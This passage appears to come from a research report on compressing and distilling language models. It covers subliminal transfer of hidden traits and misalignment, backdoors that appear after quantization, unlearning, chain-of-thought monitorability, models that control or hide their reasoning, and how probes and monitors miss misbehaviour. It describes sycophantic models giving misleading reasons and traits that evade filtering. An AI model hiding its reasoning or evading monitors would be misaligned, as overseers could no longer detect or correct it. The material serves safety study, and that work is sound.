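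Generating replies from 30 variants to 400 prompts each, at 128 tokens per reply, takes about 1.5 million tokens, or roughly a dollar at the price calculated earlier for Llama 3 70B. Judging the replies costs more. A person would need 200 hours to read all 12,000 at one minute each, and automatic judges make mistakes. In Kaya's forced-reply test, the judge model labeled 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, while human labelers marked 38 percent. A test of agents working over many turns would cost far more to run and to judge.

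Deliberate tampering makes testing the final file even more important. Kaya cites research in which attackers prepared a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. A developer that publishes weights can make and test the most common compressed versions before release, but customers can still make their own with different software or calibration data.

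## What a student inherits unseen and what it leaves behind

A company that distils its own model can test the student and read the text it trained on, but neither check is sure to reveal everything the student has acquired. In experiments since 2025, some students have picked up a teacher's traits from text in which nobody could see them. In other experiments, students copied a teacher's behaviour but not the abilities hidden in its weights. Much of the difference between these results comes from the weights the student starts with.

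### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model in a prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent normally.

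The researchers call this subliminal learning. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees. To check whether training on numbers was enough to cause it, they compared these students with others trained on numbers the same model generated without the prompt.

Misalignment passed to students in the same way. One teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code. Students trained on its number sequences became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only examples with correct answers and harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Traits also passed to students through computer code.

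A hidden reference to owls could have passed the filters, so Cloud and colleagues looked for one. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The strongest evidence against a hidden reference to the trait is that the data usually passed it on only to the teacher's own kind of model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the condition for transfer as a teacher and student with the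 same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J, the Jacobian, record how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, one step of size η changes its weights by

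Δ_S = η · JᵀJ · Δ_T

The inner product of the two changes shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student imitates. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, Δ_T is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a student that moves partly in that direction gets a little of the trait.

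In a tiny example model with two weights, u and v, the output on number tasks is u + v and the preference for owls is u. The teacher's training raises u by 0.1, which also raises its number output by 0.1. Training the student on the teacher's numbers, with a learning rate of η = 0.5, raises both of the student's weights by 0.05. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it has gained half the teacher's added preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the preference for owls might be −u, and the same training on numbers would reduce it.

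Cloud and colleagues prove the general result for a single, sufficiently small training step by a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student will move or whether the trait will become strong enough to notice. It also doesn't cover long training, because J changes as the weights change.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognize digits also changed its extra outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same inner layers. The student then trained only on random noise, learning to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. It still classified 55 percent of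 the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

During this training, about 78 percent of the steps that improved imitation also improved digit recognition. The directions that improved each task were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means identical), but their small overlap added up over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from every step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent.

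How much a student inherits also depends on which outputs it copies. In one experiment in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student copied only its digit outputs. A small, simple network picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's rate of confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, the digit outputs barely reflected the weight changes behind the confusion. In another experiment, where students copied extra outputs on random noise, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the students.

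### Steering vectors and divergence tokens

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation for language models. The researchers ran a model with and without a prompt about loving an animal and averaged the difference in its activations. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations of an unprompted model largely reproduces the effect of the prompt. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student.

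A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. Filtering out mentions of cats leaves the changed numbers in place. A student with the same weights can best reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which makes it talk about cats too. In another model, the vector that produces the same numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

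This account also helps predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that students generally picked up the ones whose vectors steered the model well. For four animals, including rabbits and giraffes, neither steering nor subliminal learning worked at all. The account is incomplete, though, because undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trait but not all of it.

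Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in the text itself and traced it to a few "divergence tokens", which appear where teachers with different traits would make different choices. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of the training mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under an owl prompt than under a neutral one. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67 percent of the total difference in a sequence. For a teacher prompted to give malicious responses, the figure was 71 percent. This fits the steering account, since a small shift in activations, like rounding, changes the chosen token only where two options were almost equally likely.

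Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to what their teacher preferred, rather than the same thing. A tester who looks only for the teacher's known trait could miss this.

### Whether it depends on how the student trains

Most experiments with open models have used LoRA, a cheap way to train a model further. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

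W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are two thin matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank in Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the student named them 21 percent of the time at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits in three models trained that way.

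How often the trait appeared also depended on the context. Nief and colleagues trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's standard system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker. When they tested it without that prompt, it named wolves only 13 percent of the time. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, which suggests that the addition acts mainly through words that appear in both training and testing. A company could therefore test a student in one context, find no sign of the trait, and deploy it in another context where the trait appears.

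Subliminal learning can occur without LoRA. The digit networks didn't use it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only a model's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into the numbers that the network processes, and the effect was stronger than with ordinary LoRA. It also appeared in Llama 3 models that had shown very little before. OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service trains models, so the GPT-4.1 results can't show how much the effect depends on LoRA. The results with full training are encouraging for companies that retrain every weight, but they mostly cover animal preferences in fairly small models.

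### Detecting a trait before training

Hu and colleagues also developed a way to identify the trait from the data. If a prompt gave the teacher its trait, no other prompt should predict the teacher's text better on average. Their method, SALVE, first trains a block of artificial input vectors to help the model predict the data. It then has the model put those vectors into words and searches for the wording that predicts the data best.

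SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The best earlier method did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. SALVE succeeded even with data that hardly affected an ordinary student, so data can carry a trait even when a student trained on them doesn't pick up the trait. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. A trait acquired during a company's own training might be similarly hard to put into words.

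The same study suggests that unrelated models are also at risk. A small model scored 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers by how well each pair agreed with a prompt about flattering users or harming people. The researchers kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs, which looked unrelated to the prompt, and trained five models on each selection. All five moved towards the intended trait, including the four unrelated to the scoring model. The researchers selected existing text rather than having a teacher write it, but Hu and colleagues also cite research in which a teacher's own text passed traits between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

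### Blocking or removing it

The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting the training data stops a student from inheriting hidden traits. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal that carries them. But Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, paraphrased only the prompts and found that students still acquired the trait in many cases.

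Liminal training adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data, then fades to zero. Tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. When students trained on number sequences, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. With mathematical reasoning, the increases were 3.3 and 0.85 points. Students given liminal training still gained 22.2 points on school mathematics problems, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training. Results varied by model, and Llama 3 8B lost 7 points of its mathematics gain.

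Liminal training failed on the digit network. Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered accuracy on digits only from 55 to 49 percent, because the student caught up as the penalty faded. The method may therefore delay the transfer of a trait more than block it, at least where training steadily pushes the student towards the teacher.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, remove a trait after training without knowing what it is. They have one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks, train a copy of the same base model on each, and compare the weight changes. The trait should appear about equally in every copy, while useful abilities vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the direction

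û ∝ S⁻¹ · Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S records how much the changes vary. Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 5, 1 and 9 along that of a useful ability. The ability has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for the ability, so the trait stands out.

STIFLE removed animal preferences without harming performance on the tasks. Exaggerating the direction instead made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a tester could identify the hidden trait. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA. They did not test traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor, which makes a model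 misbehave when it sees a trigger.

### Copying behaviour without the ability behind it

Developers sometimes want a student to inherit only some of its teacher's abilities. Unlearning is meant to remove an ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, from a trained model. Ordinary unlearning mostly hides the ability, and a little further training on the subject brings it back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect behaviour would solve this. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They call the second model the oracle, because it shows how a model would behave if it had perfectly unlearned Korean. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One student started with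 the weights of the model that knew Korean, and the other with random weights.

Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle, so a test of behaviour at that stage could not have told them apart. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one with random starting weights took about as long as the oracle. They found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

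A developer normally has no oracle, because making one means sorting all the training data and training again from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to make an imperfect teacher, then distilled it into a student of the same design that started from random weights. The student was much harder to retrain in the forgotten ability than its teacher was, and in some cases almost as hard as a model that had never seen it. The student's resistance depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. One method left the teacher with 62 percent accuracy on the arithmetic it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on the arithmetic it was meant to forget, while a better method left 80 and 1.3 percent. The student distilled from the first teacher resisted retraining less well.

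### Damaging the weights on purpose

Starting from random weights is expensive. The researchers' cheaper alternative, UNDO, partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. It replaces the weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where N is random noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random amount. The undamaged unlearned model then teaches the damaged one until it recovers at least 95 percent of its performance on the abilities it should keep, or has gone through the training data once. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability but makes the repair take longer.

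At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. For a leading model, that much compute could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distill its model and can add an unlearning step first.

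The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and a benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO made the knowledge harder to restore, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.9 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 percent of its original training data.

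Quantization can also bring back knowledge that an unlearned model seemed to have lost. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to preserve the model's other abilities. If it moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.241 and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.2. If this happens to enough weights, the quantized model is close to a quantized copy of the original, which still has the knowledge. A student trained from random weights has no earlier weights for rounding to restore, so distilling before quantizing should avoid the problem, though this is a prediction.

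### Choosing the student's starting weights

These results fit together once the starting weights are considered along with the data:

| Student's starting weights | What it learns to imitate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | Filtered numbers from a teacher with a trait | Often acquired the trait |
| An unrelated model's | The same kind of numbers | Usually did not acquire it |
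| A model that knows Korean | A model that never learned Korean | Stopped showing its Korean but relearned it quickly |
| Random | A model that never learned Korean | Relearned Korean slowly |

The starting weights determine what the student can pick up from the data in the first two rows, and what it already has and may keep in the last two. So Drexler's hope that a compact system will lose whatever its task doesn't require is more plausible for a student trained from scratch than for one that inherits weights. Christiano's scheme is more exposed to subliminal learning if each new student starts from the weights of the copies that helped teach it.

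A company that suspects a flaw in its model has reason to choose a student with a different base. DeepSeek's smaller R1 students, for example, started from other companies' models, which should make subliminal learning from R1 less likely. If no suitable base exists, the company would have to train one, which costs more. Nvidia's Minitron models, which were made by pruning, needed far less training because they kept some of their teacher's weights. Those weights might also keep hidden abilities or make hidden traits easier to pass on, but the experiments described here didn't test pruned students.

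Filtering out bad examples is still worthwhile, because students also learn from what the text openly contains. But Cloud and colleagues warn that filtering may not be enough if the teacher has a hidden flaw, especially if it behaves well only when tested. The *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to cover where a model and its training data came from. Developers would then have to record which model wrote each dataset and which weights each student started from, so that anyone who later finds a flaw in a teacher can identify the students at risk.

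There is little evidence about the largest models. The open models in the subliminal learning experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer among OpenAI's leading models. The language-model students also trained on fixed sets of examples, whereas many developers now use on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation gives the student more information about the teacher's probabilities, but on text the student wrote itself, so it could strengthen or weaken subliminal learning. Lee and colleagues' clearest results come from models with 100 million weights, about a ten-thousandth the size of the largest open models.

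## Whether smaller models are easier to monitor

If a student inherits a flaw that nobody finds before release, a monitor may still catch it in use by reading what each instance writes and does. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought before they answer, which can show why an instance did something. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from such evidence. If small models were more monitorable than large ones, that would partly make up for the extra work of supervising so many of them.

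### Why size might matter

A language model normally does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back while working out later tokens. A larger model usually has more layers, so it can do more steps before writing anything down. Suppose a task takes 12 steps in sequence. A smaller model that can do two steps internally has to write down at least five intermediate results before the answer, while a larger model that can do six needs to write down only one, so a monitor has much more to read from the smaller model.

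Smaller models could also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that they may be worse at using a chain of thought, which could make it a poorer guide to what they do.

A chain of thought doesn't have to include everything to be useful. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text isn't completely faithful, because it doesn't fully reflect the model's internal calculation, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. But a chain that contains all the relevant information doesn't help if the monitor can't understand it.

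### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something about the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
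- **Process:** the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the monitor has to predict something that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. A monitor that never flags anything is right 98 percent of the time but scores zero. One that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25. A good score can still mean a lot of wasted effort, since 98 of the 114 alarms here are false.

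Interventions need an extra correction because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If it gives that answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 80 percent with it, only about three quarters of that 80 percent is due to the hint. Guan and colleagues estimate these rates from 30 attempts with the change and 30 without, so some apparent effects are noise. They now use 60 percent of the attempts to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. Under this procedure, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be unreliable.

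In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But they were very hard to monitor on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its behaviour to please the user. Agreeing with someone takes little calculation, which may be why the reasoning revealed so little.

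For *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100, with the larger models both deeper and wider. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability wherever two models had the same average score on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and a set of Codeforces programming problems. A small model that reasoned for longer could match the score of a large one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but this took more inference compute.

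This is the best evidence that small models have an advantage, but it comes from one training run per size, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. The capability tests also closely resembled the training tasks. The results predate the improved treatment of noise, and they don't help when a large model at high effort can do something that no small model can.

### What the extra reasoning costs

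Suppose a model with 70 billion weights solves a problem after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and one with 8 billion weights needs 30,000 tokens to do as well. These token counts are invented. At the usual 2 FLOP per weight for each token, the larger model would use 280 trillion FLOP and the smaller one 480 trillion.

| Choice | Reasoning tokens | Compute (trillion FLOP) | Ability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
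| Large model, low effort | 2,000 | 280 | Baseline | Lowest |
| Small model, high effort | 30,000 | 480 | Same | Highest |
| Large model, same compute as the small one | 3,400 | 480 | Slightly higher | In between |

The small model uses 1.7 times as much compute as the large one at low effort. It would have used less than the large one if it had needed fewer than 17,500 tokens. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" both for this kind of extra compute and for the ability a developer gives up by not using that compute on the large model.

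The small model also takes longer. If both models wrote 100 tokens a second, the small one would need five minutes and the large one 20 seconds, although a small model usually writes faster. Its reasoning also takes up more memory. With the cache sizes of the two Llama 3 models, each small instance would need about 3.9 GB for its reasoning by the end, and each large one about 0.7 GB. Eight H100s would have room for about 160 small instances or 760 large ones, so using a small model that has to reason this long may not allow more copies.

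A developer can sometimes avoid making this tradeoff on every task by asking the model follow-up questions only when a case looks suspicious. When OpenAI asked its models such questions, for example whether they had used a hint, and gave the new reasoning to the monitor, monitorability generally improved, especially at low effort. The models revealed more in their reasoning about the follow-up question than in their answers to it. The experiment was preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question.

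### When a task forces a model to write

Some evidence suggests that larger models depend more on the reasoning they write out. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open models on a puzzle in which four letters start in four boxes and swap places up to 24 times. Each model writes the contents of every box after each swap, and Xin then changes one of the written steps.

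Suppose the boxes contain B, A, C, D, and Xin changes the written step to C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step continues with C, A, D, B, while a model that has kept track internally gives the correct result, B, A, D, C. The last column below shows how often the Qwen3 models' answers followed the altered step.

| Model | Correct up to the edited step, before the edit (%) | Two swaps solved without writing steps (%) | Followed the altered step (%) |
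|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 23.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 46.3 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, rounded to 4 bits | 88.3 | 37.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The smallest model often failed to follow the altered step because it couldn't solve the puzzle. But the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right before the edit. The figure for those problems was 43.5 percent for the smallest model and 99.6 percent for the largest.

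Larger models solved many more two-swap puzzles without writing any steps (middle column), which fits the argument that they can do more internally. With four or more swaps, no model did better than guessing unless it wrote the steps down. The size advantage that OpenAI found should therefore be greatest on tasks that a large model can do internally and a small one can't. On longer tasks, both have to write out their steps, and the larger model may use them more consistently.

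Xin says earlier studies also disagree. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that on many tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, but Bentham and colleagues later showed that this kind of measurement is closely tied to accuracy. Xin's puzzle is artificial and the largest model tested has only 14 billion weights, so the result may not apply to frontier models, which can do far more internally.

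### Control over the chain of thought

A chain of thought is more reliable for monitoring if the model can't easily control it. OpenAI's 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests this control with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

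In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control over how they wrote their reasoning, though the effect levelled off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell by a factor of more than ten during the reinforcement learning of one 7-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that small models that reason at length are easier to monitor. However, following an instruction to reason in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding misbehaviour, and a model may be better at one than the other.

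OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that its newest model had far more control over its chain of thought. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, when instructed to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Unlike in earlier models, its control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

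GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, scored 23.2 percent. This fits the earlier finding about size, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from other differences between the two models. OpenAI left out GPT-6 Luna, which is weaker still and would have been a useful comparison for readers interested in cheap models.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so Astra's lower monitorability doesn't mean it misbehaves more.

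Most of the decrease comes from shorter reasoning. According to the system card, Astra more often writes an empty or nearly empty chain of thought, and the gap with Sol narrows when their chains are equally long, but it remains on two of the tests. In one of these, Astra changed its answers to health questions after seeing a patient's opinion, but gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's actions and final answers alone were more informative to a monitor than Sol's.

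The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but the more than eightfold increase is consistent with more capable models needing to write less.

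How much of its reasoning a model writes out may not depend on its size. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Looping lets a model do more internal calculation without adding weights, so a small looped model might also write less. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that control is separate from how much the model can do without writing. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Kokotajlo has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

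### Smaller models are not compressed models

OpenAI's size experiment compared separately trained models, so it did not test how compressing a large model affects its monitorability. The argument about internal calculation applies differently to each kind of compression. A 4-bit copy has as many layers as the original and can do nearly the same calculation for each token, so there is little reason to expect it to write down more of its steps. Removing layers might make a model write down more. A distilled student may be too small to do its teacher's unwritten steps internally, but it learns from text that leaves them out.

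OpenAI tested one distilled student, the 8-billion-weight model trained from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. But the comparison did not include the teacher, so the result can't show what distillation changed.

Xin's 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B is a more direct test. It followed altered steps 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for the original. On problems where the steps had been right before the edit, the figures were 87.9 and 91.2 percent, so the copy relied slightly less on its own text. Its accuracy fell more, from 85.0 to 67.7 percent on problems with 24 swaps. A drop in accuracy per step from about 99.3 to 98.4 percent would produce that result.

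*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models could explain their own answers after quantization. The models had 7 to 72 billion weights. They either explained an answer or edited a text just enough to change their answer to it. An edit counted as an unfaithful explanation if it didn't produce the new answer. Quantization lowered the quality of the explanations by up to 4.4 percent and their faithfulness by up to 3.9 percent, with larger models losing less faithfulness.

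In one study, 48 participants rated the quantized models' explanations as up to 8.5 percent less coherent and trustworthy. A language model acting as judge largely missed this decline, so automatic checks of compressed models may miss such declines too. The tests used short tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, so they don't show how well a monitor would do with an agent's long reasoning.

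Heavily quantized models reason at greater length, but the extra text may give a monitor very little information, even though longer chains are usually easier to monitor. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that the models often reached a correct intermediate answer and then failed to settle on it. Quantization left mathematical tokens fairly stable and mostly affected words that express hesitation or begin a new line of thought. Discouraging 50 such expressions shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent and gave a better balance between accuracy and compute.

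Training a model to shorten its reasoning may harm monitoring less than the lost length suggests. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that such training mostly reduced faithfulness but largely preserved monitorability. Developers can also try to train for monitorability directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests several ways to do this in models with 4 to 24 billion weights, including a form of distillation applied only to the chain of thought.

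### Looking inside the network

If models write down less, overseers can try to read their activations instead. A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations h, calculates a score

s = w · h + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The numbers in w and b come from training on examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Good results from probing a model's activations don't guarantee that monitoring its chain of thought will work, or the reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three open reasoning models. On questions about security flaws in software, probes found relevant information in the activations, and disabling parts of the activations changed the models' behaviour. Yet a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most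 common label. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Monitoring cheap copies depends largely on whether a probe built for the original model still works on them. Quantization barely changed the refusal direction in Kadadekar's tests, which is some reason for optimism, but Kaya found shifts along that direction that could make a probe's threshold unreliable. Suppose harmful requests score 3 on average, harmless ones score 1, and the alarm goes off above 2. If rounding lowers every score by 1.2, harmful requests average 1.8 and the probe misses most of them, although its scores still separate the two groups just as well. An overseer could fix this by running labelled examples through the compressed model and choosing a new threshold.

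Structured pruning causes more trouble because it can remove some of the channels that the probe uses. A distilled student with layers of a different width can't use the original probe, and even at the same width, its activations may represent things differently, so the student needs a new probe trained on its own activations. The same problem affects feature dictionaries, which break activations down into many separate directions that researchers can label. Rebuilding a dictionary takes much more work than moving one threshold. None of the studies described here tested either tool on a model and then on its compressed version, so these are predictions based on how the tools work.

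Developers could also design a network from the start to be easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero and each unit has only a few connections. This makes it easier for researchers to trace circuits, the small groups of connected units that carry out a particular task. But these models are expensive to train, so they are poorly suited to making cheap copies. Pruning also sets many weights to zero, but it is unlikely to bring the same benefit, because the criteria Wanda and SparseGPT use to remove weights don't favour circuits that people can follow.

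## Whether review can keep up, and whether copies fail together

Even if a model's reasoning is easy to monitor, somebody has to look at what the monitor flags. With thousands of instances, that can take more people than a company has.

### Three thousand alarms a day

Suppose a company has 30,000 agents, as Anthropic had in August 2026, and each agent completes 20 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish. Suppose also that one run in 100,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and that the monitor catches 80 percent of those runs but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. These rates are assumptions.

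| | Runs per day | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour | 6 | about 5 |
| Harmless | 599,994 | about 3,000 |

Only about one flag in 600 is real. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all takes 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people working full time. Each would see a real case about once every 13 working days, and people seldom stay alert for something that rare. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 125,000.

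A second monitor could check the flags before a person sees them. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would leave about 15 false alarms and 4 real cases a day, which one person could handle. But if half of the false alarms come from runs that look suspicious to both monitors, more than 1,500 false alarms a day would remain.

Testing before release is unlikely to catch the rarest faults. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a million runs, yet that fault would appear about every other day in this company's use. A 95 percent chance of catching it before release would require about 3 million runs, which is five days' work for all 30,000 agents.

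### How people review agents' work

Little research describes how people oversee agents in everyday work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, nearly all of whom used software agents several times a week. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

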